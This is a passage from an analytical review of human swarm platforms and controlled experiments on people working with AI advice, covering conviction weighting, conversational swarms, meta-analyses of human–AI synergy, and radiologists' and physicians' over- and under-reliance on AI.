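The weights in the equation are the hardest part to assess. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* that the software sets each person's influence at every time step according to their "conviction", which it infers from how their magnet moves compared with everyone else's. The paper does not give the algorithm. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, adds that the company trained its algorithms on data about how groups behave, and that a separate neural network later estimates the group's confidence in its answer.

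Weighting can reverse a result. Suppose six people pull towards A and four pull equally hard the opposite way, towards B. With equal weights, A wins by 6 to 4. If the software gives each of the four a weight of 1.6, B wins by 6.4 to 6. This improves the decision if the four know more than the others, but the weighting may only reward people who move a mouse decisively. To find out, an outsider would need the algorithm, or at least a way to compare the result with the equal-weight result.

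The calculation that follows a swarm is public. In the study by Patel and colleagues, 13 radiologists in two groups estimated the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. They pulled the puck to one of five ranges, such as 0–5% or 5–25%, and software then turned the pulls into a single figure. It gave each range a weight of

F(i)² / Σ F(a)²

where F(i) is the net pull towards range i and the sum covers all five ranges. The final figure was the weighted average of the ranges' midpoints. For example, if 60% of the pull goes towards 5–25% (midpoint 15%) and 40% towards 0–5% (midpoint 2.5%), the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the result is about 11%. Without squaring it would be 10%, so the formula favours the side with more pull.

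Publishing this formula is of limited help because the pulls that go into it presumably already reflect the secret conviction weights. Patel and colleagues also share their data only on request, while Willcox and colleagues put data from over 350 swarms online with their analysis code. Other researchers can use these to study how people behave in swarms, but not to rebuild the platform. An independent team could still test whether the company's software gives accurate answers, but not how much of any benefit came from the weighting, or whether an old result still applied after the company had changed the algorithm.

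### Conversational swarms

The puck cannot record why people prefer an answer, and someone has to list the possible answers beforehand. Conversational swarms use text chat to avoid both limits. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) point out in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* that each person added to a large meeting leaves everyone with less time to speak and fewer replies. Their platform, Thinkscape, divides a large group into chat rooms of about 4 to 7 people.

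To link the conversations in these rooms, each room has an AI "observer", which summarises the discussion, and a "surrogate", which posts summaries from a neighbouring room as though it were another participant. The design is based on schools of fish, where each fish reacts only to a few neighbours but a change of direction still spreads through the whole school.

The software also works out the group's answer from the chat. After every five messages in a room, or at most 15 seconds after a new one, a language model scores each person's preference for each answer from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 for any answer the person has not mentioned. The answer with the highest average score across all the rooms wins. In the trial, 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms had six minutes to predict which of six candidates the American public would support most. They gave 410 reasons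 for and against the candidates, and settled on Ron DeSantis.

Strength of feeling affects the result, as it does with the magnets. Suppose four people out of ten argue forcefully for A and score +3 each, while the other six mildly prefer B and score +1 each. A wins with an average of 1.2 against 0.6, although most of the group prefers B. The result also depends on how the language model rates tone, so a person who habitually hedges may count for less than an equally well-informed person who writes bluntly. The 2023 paper reports that a manual check found the labels highly accurate, but its account of the method gives no error rate.

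*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version in which any room can receive material from any other, and a "matchmaking subsystem" chooses where it goes. The paper states that the AI agents add no content of their own and that strongly supported ideas generally spread faster. Unanimous AI's web page on the technology, *Hyperchat AI*, instead describes sending each room the arguments most likely to challenge it.

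Spreading popular arguments should help a group agree quickly, while spreading challenges should expose more people to dissent. Even an agent that adds nothing new affects the debate through what it leaves out. Neither source gives the rule for choosing which arguments to spread.

The company's claims about scale also go well beyond its tests. The 2024 paper suggests the method could connect thousands or millions of people, but the largest study it mentions had 245 people in 47 rooms. In August 2026, Unanimous AI (2026) announced a multilingual version for groups of up to 250, after a demonstration with 114 people speaking seven languages.

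### AI agents that join the discussion

In 2026, Unanimous AI introduced agents that contribute to a discussion without being asked. In June, Unanimous AI (2026) announced that 44 football fans and 11 "Contributor Agents" had debated who would win the World Cup, with the agents making their own points and counterpoints. The company's blog post *We've Been Busy* (2026) described the agents as taking part "as peers".

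In August, Unanimous AI (2026) launched them as a product called (Co)agents. One kind searches an organisation's own data, another searches the internet, and a third suggests new ideas. (The launch announcement also describes a World Cup session with 80 people and 20 agents, without explaining how it relates to the smaller one.)

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) explains how the internet-searching agents work. They can also post unprompted, unlike an earlier agent in a 2024 study by Unanimous AI and Carnegie Mellon University, which gave groups baseball statistics only when somebody asked. When there is new chat activity, a language model scores how urgently the group needs information. The score is high if somebody has asked the agent a question or voiced uncertainty about a specific fact,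 and lower if extra facts would only add depth. The software weighs urgency against how much conversation has passed since the agent last posted. If the balance favours posting, the agent adds a short message based on what it has found online and cites its source.

The study put these agents into groups of four or five people predicting baseball results. The agents wrote 18% of the messages in their groups, and people wrote about as much as they did without an agent. Accuracy improved on one of two kinds of forecast.

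Choosing which fact to post can sway a group much as an opinion would, although Schumann and colleagues stress that the agents supply evidence and are not designed to offer opinions. In one of their examples, a group doubted the San Francisco Giants' pitching, and the agent posted that the Giants' pitcher had done well in recent games. The group moved towards San Francisco but still narrowly favoured the Boston Red Sox, who won by two runs. The fact had shifted the forecast towards the losing team, but it had also brought the predicted margin closer to the real one.

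### Why a group might beat its members

The usual starting point is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose seven people each answer a yes/no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least four of them are. Adding the probabilities that exactly four, five, six or seven people are right gives

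0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 = 0.874

If seven people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. With 25 such people, the figure is about 98%. The effect reverses when people are wrong more often than right. If each of the seven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose that on one question in five, everyone has read the same wrong article and answers wrongly. On the other questions, each person is independently right 87.5% of the time, so individuals are still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of seven is now right only 79.5% of the time. Adding thousands more people who had read the same article would raise that by at most half a percentage point, because they would all get the same questions wrong.

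A similar limit applies to averages of numerical estimates. If each person's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then the variance of the average of n estimates is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance of the average shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ². The table shows the typical error of the average (its standard deviation) when each person's typical error is 10 points.

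| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 250 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

At a correlation of 0.2, 250 people are worth about five independent ones. The correlation can be much higher. Steyvers and colleagues estimated it at about 0.7 between two people in their photograph experiment. The formula also covers only random error. If everyone tends to guess too low, the average will be too low however many people take part.

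This is a reason to doubt that larger swarms will keep getting smarter. It also suggests a risk in adding AI agents. If the agents in every room run on the same model and find the same web pages, the rooms may start making the same mistakes.

### Whether people should see each other's answers

Both formulas describe people who judge separately, but members of a swarm influence one another. Interaction can make individuals more accurate, because people learn from others who know more, but it can also make their errors more alike. Suppose seven people start with a typical error of 10 points and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, then talk until their typical error is 7 points and the correlation is 0.7. Each person is now more accurate, but the typical error of their average has risen from 5.6 to 6.0 points. People who say they made better decisions in a swarm may therefore be right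 about their own judgments even if the group's average became less accurate.

Patel and colleagues cite research on both sides of this problem. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked people to estimate factual quantities and let them revise their estimates after seeing others' answers. The estimates moved closer together and people became more confident, but the group's collective error did not decrease, so agreement and confidence were poor signs of accuracy.

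Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the effect of exchanging estimates on a group's accuracy depends on who influences whom. In decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, the exchange made the group's average more accurate. People whose first estimates were better tended to revise them less, so they drew the others towards the truth. In centralised networks, one well-connected person could pull the whole group towards their own estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

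These results can both be true, because influence helps when the people who hold firm know more than the others. Conviction weighting, which gives stubborn people extra weight, likewise helps only if they tend to be more accurate. A scout bee's enthusiasm reflects the quality of its site, but a person may pull hard out of loyalty to a team.

It is unclear which study better predicts how a swarm will perform. On the Swarm platform, everyone sees the puck and the other magnets, so the whole group reacts to the same signal at once. These conditions are close to those in the study by Lorenz and colleagues. The ratings that Willcox and colleagues collected also moved closer together.

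Thinkscape's small rooms look more like a decentralised network. The 2023 paper on conversational swarms argues that they limit social influence, because a forceful person directly reaches only a few others. That is a reasonable argument for the design, but the matchmaking software can still send one person's argument to every room, so a few members may have far more influence than the rest even if all are nominally equal. Only experiments that compare a swarm's answers with the pooled independent answers of the same people can show whether the interaction helped.

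### Who controls the swarm

Unanimous AI (2026) described its technology as keeping people "firmly in the loop". This is fair in the causal sense for the original Swarm platform, but less clearly so for discussions in which AI agents also argue for answers. In both cases, people supply judgements and an algorithm weighs them. Members do not set their own weights, choose which arguments reach which room or decide how a language model scores their messages.

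The August announcement says that participants keep full control because the (Co)agents' contributions are visible, attributed, auditable and open to challenge. These protections are useful against a misleading message, but they do not let a member see that an argument never reached their room, or that the software gave a colleague's opinion more weight than theirs. A member who disagrees with the final answer cannot override it. The organisation running the session can reject the answer, but the company controls how the software produces it.

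A swarm also does not supervise a separate AI system unless somebody compares its answers with the system's. Patel and colleagues tested one way to combine the two, by replacing a diagnostic model's answers with the swarms' on the 20 X-rays, out of 50, where the model was least confident. They applied this deferral rule after the swarms had judged all 50 X-rays without seeing the model's output. Like other deferral rules, it would miss the model's confident errors.

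Using a swarm as a reviewer would also take a lot of specialist time. Seven radiologists each spent two hours on 50 images, including the separate readings they made first, which is almost 17 minutes of specialist time per image. The radiologists were anonymous to one another, and no single person made the diagnosis. If a hospital needed somebody to answer for the result, it would have to ask a doctor to review and sign it. That doctor would be as tempted to accept the swarm's answer without checking as someone reviewing a model's answer.

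## Controlled experiments with one person and one model

On average, controlled experiments have found augmentation but not synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 comparisons in total.

### The size of the gain and the loss

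The experiments used different scales, such as the share of images classified correctly or the error in predicted house prices. Vaccaro and colleagues converted them all to a common one, Hedges' g:

g = J × (combination's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J is a correction just below 1 that matters only in small samples. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

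People working with AI scored higher than people alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but lower than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular system. Almost 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, so some combinations did much better than the average and others much worse.

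The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the synergy results, and they point out that researchers would be more likely to hold back failures than successes. However, the synergy test is slightly biased against the combination, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher of their two scores may be due to luck, and the combination has to beat that score.

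### The task and the stronger partner

About 85% of the comparisons involved decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, the combination did slightly better (g = +0.19). But that result comes from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, so it does not establish that people and AI create better work together. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work can be split more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail.

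Which partner was better alone mattered even more. Where the person was better, the combination beat both partners (g = +0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination beat the person by a larger margin (g = +0.74) but did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54).

Two tasks from one study illustrate this. They used the same participant pool and interface, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
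|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI misidentified 27 of every 100 bird images, and participants must have corrected at least 17 of those errors to reach 90% accuracy. For every 100 hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers to wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. The results of the two tasks fit this explanation, because the AI's error rate was the same in both and so cannot account for the difference in results. But the tasks also differ in how easily people can check the AI's answer. Someone looking at a bird can often see that the AI's label doesn't match it, while a well-written fake review may contain nothing to check.

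In more than 95% of the systems tested in these experiments, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = +0.22), but it came from only four comparisons and had a wide confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87). The evidence for a loss therefore mainly concerns people reviewing an AI's answers, and is of little use for judging other ways of dividing the work.

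### The same pattern with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. This time AI agents did most of the work, searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers under a plan the researchers had registered in advance. The two analyses share almost no studies.

| | Studies from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly older kinds of AI | Studies of generative AI, to October 2026 |
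|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the second figure | 370 | 171 |

The new analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 54 of its 451 experiments with generative AI measured how the AI did alone. The rest cannot test for synergy, because they can show whether the AI helped the person but not whether the person helped the AI. Removing eight unusual experiments shrinks the estimated loss from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

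An analysis by AI agents needs more checking than this one has had. The researchers reviewed samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It also found no errors in the numbers taken from 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar mistakes. The close match with the earlier analysis, for which people extracted the data, is somewhat reassuring.

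In the new analysis, experiments that divided the labour between the person and the AI had better results on both augmentation and synergy. This supports the earlier suggestion that the arrangement matters, but it is only an association. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Radiologists given good and bad advice

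Experiments with radiologists help explain why a person may not benefit from a good model. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

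Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of pneumonia is 50%, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also gives 80%. If the AI's prediction were independent of the shadow, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability is still 80%.

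A radiologist can both gain too much confidence when the AI agrees and learn too little when it disagrees. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design sends each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. This supports deferral over having a person review every output, and the evidence comes from professionals doing their own kind of work.

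Other radiologists have relied on AI too much. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
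|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that radiologists can be poor at catching a tool's errors, but not how many errors a hospital should expect, because a real tool that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long.

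A study of brain scans gives a more hopeful result, but a less certain one, because it had only nine readers, three at each level of experience.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Because each reader saw the same scans both ways, differences in scan difficulty cannot explain the change. But each figure comes from just 30 readings, too few to conclude that very experienced readers are unaffected by false marks.

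### Physicians with language models

Physicians can question a language model and ask for its reasons, unlike other kinds of AI assistant, but early trials still produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second (2025), on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

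One possible explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this by building a version of GPT-4 for collaboration. It was meant to assess the case independently, then list where its assessment and the clinician's agreed and disagreed, and comment on both. Seventy clinicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Some saw the AI's assessment first, while others answered before consulting it. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source.

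| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then used the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who used the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone.) Both ways of using the AI clearly improved on conventional resources. Neither differed significantly from the AI alone, but the AI's average came from 30 responses, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. A better design may have narrowed the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but the trial produced no evidence of synergy.

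A stronger model did not close the gap either. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for help. In April 2026, 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Software compared the plans with lists of actions that specialists had rated as helpful or harmful.

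Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some barely used the assistant, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. They often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

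The physicians and the model knew different things, and the combination lost some of this knowledge. The calculation works partly because a management plan is a list, so a physician can add the AI's suggestions without giving up their own, which isn't possible when choosing between two diagnoses. The scoring may also understate the physicians' ability. It counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and many of the missing actions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may have thought they didn't need to write down.

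AI also helped in a simulation closer to an ordinary appointment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations without AI (65%) and 105 of 140 with it (75%). This is good evidence of augmentation in that setting, but not of synergy.

An experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, makes it possible to see where a combination goes wrong. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with links to its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The paper's counts also reveal how CORA did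 alone:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. With its help, the physicians' accuracy rose by 11.8 points but remained 4.9 points below CORA's own. In terms of the net-gain formula, they corrected 34% of CORA's errors and replaced 10% of its correct answers with wrong ones, but CORA had seven times as many correct answers as errors.

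In 61 of those 67 losses, the physician began with a wrong answer, saw the right one and did not adopt it. The physicians also abandoned 17 correct answers when CORA was wrong. The same group can therefore trust a model too little on some cases and too much on others, so simply advising them to trust it more or less is unhelpful.

CORA's own accuracy may be overstated, because the questions came from published collections that its underlying model could have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, a CORA system built on a model from the same family was right 62.2% of the time. The two sets differ in format, so the scores are not directly comparable, but physicians might add more on cases that are unfamiliar to the model.

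### Explanations, an independent first answer and feedback

Designers have proposed several ways to help people tell good advice from bad. The most popular is to have the AI explain its answer so that a person can notice faulty reasoning. Another is to show how confident the AI is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy.

The 2026 analysis did find larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. This supports explanations less than it seems to, because persuasive explanations raise accuracy when the AI is usually right, even if they also lead people to follow its errors more often. *AI Consilium* describes two experiments that point to this danger. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov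 and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Links to sources should be more useful than explanations, since a physician can read the source. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer before choosing their own answer.

| Situation | Desirable response | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
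|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases. Without such a source, they kept it in 23 of 25. Apparent support also went with better use of correct advice. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive sources, so the wrong answers that had them may also have been more plausible in themselves. The numbers are small, but they show that people can over-rely on AI even when they are made to stop and inspect the evidence, because the evidence can mislead them too.

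Asking clinicians to judge a case before seeing the AI's output brought no clear benefit in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Clinicians who answered first scored 3 points lower overall than those who saw the AI first, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. They also took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded clinicians who had not followed the instructions.

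That trial is a weak test of over-reliance, because the researchers did not plant wrong advice. Judging first may hurt when the AI is right and help when it is wrong, so an accurate AI would mostly reveal the harm. The clinicians also pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. It was told to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. The arrangement may have kept the clinicians' first judgement independent but not the AI's. A designer could avoid this by withholding the clinician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

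Feedback is the most promising of these remedies, though the evidence is still indirect. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had a chance to learn, and usually they did not. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little way to learn when the AI was reliable.

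| Experiments | Synergy with feedback (g) | Synergy without feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| AI gave explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Across all the experiments, the evidence that feedback made a difference was weak. It was stronger in those where the AI also gave explanations, with the data about 21 times more likely if feedback mattered than if it didn't. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation only once they have learned from the outcomes when to believe it. That would help explain why explanations seemed useless on average in the original meta-analysis.

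However, the combination of explanations and feedback appears in only 24 comparisons from four papers, and the uncertainty range around its positive score includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so those that offered it may also have had easier tasks or a more helpful AI. Berger and colleagues checked other features one at a time and found the same direction of effect, but they say that only direct experiments can establish the cause.

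Giving feedback also takes work, because someone has to find out the right answer, which is as hard here as in learning to defer, and get it to the reviewer soon enough to be useful. An organisation could instead have reviewers practise on old cases with known outcomes, though the benefit would fade if the model or the mix of cases changed.

### Lay participants, old models and a strict test

Many of these experiments used crowdworkers or students who had little reason to care about the answer. All 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings. Berger and colleagues found that 141 involved pay linked to performance, 88 involved no incentive, and the other 141 came from papers with no information on incentives. The average is therefore limited evidence about a hospital or a bank.

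The evidence on whether professionals do better is mixed. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other people did. Professionals can also make the same mistakes, as the radiologists did when they ignored good predictions and followed bad ones. None of these experiments can reproduce real responsibility. A radiologist who might miss a patient's cancer may check the AI more carefully than a volunteer would, or less carefully at the end of a long shift in which the AI has been right every time.

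Reliance on older models is a particular problem for the 2024 meta-analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise capable AI, points out that the analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. This could have been the start of an improvement, but the larger loss in the 2026 analysis, which covers only generative AI, is evidence against that.

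The age of the model also matters less for some experiments than for others. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), which appears to be the registration for the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, dates the experiment to the first five months of 2022, so its finding about average performance may not hold for a current tool. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used no working AI and tested how people respond to advice they believe comes from one.

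Better models may make synergy harder to reach. Compared with the better partner working alone, human-AI combinations did worst when that partner was the AI, and each improvement in the models increases the number of tasks where it is. The 2026 trial with GPT-5.4 fits this pattern. A higher score alone does not make a newer model a better partner, but it could become one if it got good at showing people where it was likely to be wrong.

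A stronger objection is that synergy is too strict a test where nobody would be allowed to use the AI alone. Augmentation matters more in those cases, and the evidence for it is mostly favourable. Time matters as well. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people with AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials as accurately as people working by hand, and much faster. Malone, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, argues that organisations should redesign how people and AI work together rather than stop combining them.

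Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still improve safety, but most experiments could not detect this because they count every error equally. Wu and colleagues instead gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, and physicians with AI still scored below many of the AI systems alone. More than 80% of the AI systems' own severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, and a reviewer who only checks what the AI wrote will tend to miss those.

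## Experiments on human swarms

A human swarm is worth organising only if it does better than *independent pooling*, which means averaging or counting judgements that the same people made separately. A fair comparison also requires people to put the same effort into both methods, because they may improve on a second look whether or not they interact.

Most of the experiments come from Unanimous AI itself. Several don't compare the swarm's answers with pooled individual answers. In those that do, people often consider the questions a second time in the swarm, while the pooled answers come from their first attempt.

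### Chest X-rays at Stanford and Duke

The most detailed test is the 2019 study by Patel and colleagues. It tested 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke, in one group of seven and one of six. Each group read the same 50 chest X-rays, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. For each X-ray, the radiologists first estimated the probability of pneumonia independently, then moved the puck together. The researchers based the true diagnoses on the original radiology report, follow-up scans, treatment and recovery, a stronger standard than a panel's opinion.

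They also ran two AI models on the films. CheXNet was an existing model, and CheXMax was the same model after they retrained it on better-labelled X-rays. Two groups read every film, so the swarm results cover 100 group diagnoses.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, on average | 76% | about 64% | about 85% |
| Average of the group's separate estimates | 80% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
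| Swarm | 84% | 70% | 93.3% |
| CheXMax alone | 82% | 90% | 76.7% |
| CheXMax, with its doubtful films sent to the swarm | 91% | 87.5% | 93.3% |

In each group, the swarm got 42 films right and the average of separate estimates got 40. This difference was not statistically significant in either group alone, only when the researchers pooled the groups, which counts every film twice. If a swarm and an average disagreed on 10% of films, and the swarm was right on 70% of those, researchers would need nearly 500 films to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

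The swarm's lead looks even smaller on another measure in the paper, the AUC, which is the chance that a film with pneumonia gets a higher probability than a film without it. In the larger group, the AUC was 0.840 for the swarm and 0.838 for the average, and in the smaller group it was 0.883 and 0.873. The swarm was barely better at telling which films looked more like pneumonia. Most of its lead came from a few films that it placed on the correct side of the 50% cut-off, and a different cut-off for the average might have eliminated that lead.

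The radiologists had also studied each film before the swarm began. Nobody tested whether averaging their estimates after a second look alone would have done as well. Without that comparison, the swarm's gain of two films could be due to interaction, reconsidering, the platform's secret weighting or luck.

The company's later accounts make the result sound stronger. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reports that swarms of doctors in the Stanford work made 33% fewer diagnostic errors than "traditional methods". In the 2019 study, the swarm's error rate (16%) was a third lower than that of single radiologists (24%), but only a fifth lower than that of a plain average (20%).

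### Sending the doubtful films to the swarm

The result that matters most for human oversight is the last row of the table. CheXMax raised too many false alarms, and the swarms missed too many cases of pneumonia. Patel and colleagues therefore combined them, using the swarms' answers on the model's 20 least confident films. With two swarms, that made 40 diagnoses. The swarms agreed with the model on 29 of them and overruled it on 11, correctly in 10 cases and wrongly in one. Over 100 diagnoses, that gives

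82 + 10 − 1 = 91

This is a good example of synergy, since the combination beat both the swarm (84) and the model (82). Deferral helped because the swarms, though only slightly more accurate than the model overall, were much better on films that the model had weakly flagged as pneumonia.

The 10 corrections are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only five films, each counted once per swarm. The paper's totals imply that the 20 films included seven weak positives, of which five were false alarms, and both swarms overruled the model on all five. On the other two weak positives, which did show pneumonia, the swarms agreed with the model three times and wrongly overruled it once. The model called the other 13 films clear, and both swarms agreed every time, including on two films where the model had missed pneumonia.

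Most of the gain was also available without any radiologists. CheXMax called a film positive if its score was above about 4%. If the cut-off had been 5.5%, the top of the doubtful band, the model would have cleared all seven weak positives. It would have been right about five and wrong about two. Counting each film twice as before, that gives

82 + 10 − 4 = 88

In that case, the swarms themselves contributed three correct diagnoses in 100, the three times they kept a correct finding of pneumonia. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the swarms, because the new cut-off was chosen with hindsight, whereas the researchers had set the original one on other data. But hindsight also helped the 91% figure, because the researchers designed the combination after seeing how the swarms and the model differed on these same 50 films, and used the same films to choose the doubtful band.

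They did check whether the exact band mattered. Sending between 14% and 32% of the films to the swarms gave an accuracy of 88% to 92%. Sending more lowered accuracy, which was back at 84% when the swarms decided every film. This makes it less likely that one lucky choice of band produced the result, although a check on the same films can't replace a test on new ones.

The study did not test a plain average of the radiologists' separate estimates on the same 20 films, but the published figures limit what that test could have found. Across all 30 films without pneumonia, averaging produced three false alarms in one group and two in the other. Even if all of these were on the five films the model had wrongly flagged, averaging would still have made five of the 10 corrections, and it might have made all 10. The study is therefore better evidence for asking several radiologists about doubtful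 films than for having them move a puck.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict:

- The results table gives the combination 91% accuracy, but the text gives 92%.
- The text has the swarms and CheXMax disagreeing 24 times and each being right 12 times. Their totals of 84 and 82 would require a split of 13 to 11.
- A figure caption has the model right on 11 of 15 weak positives. The counts in the text imply four of 14.
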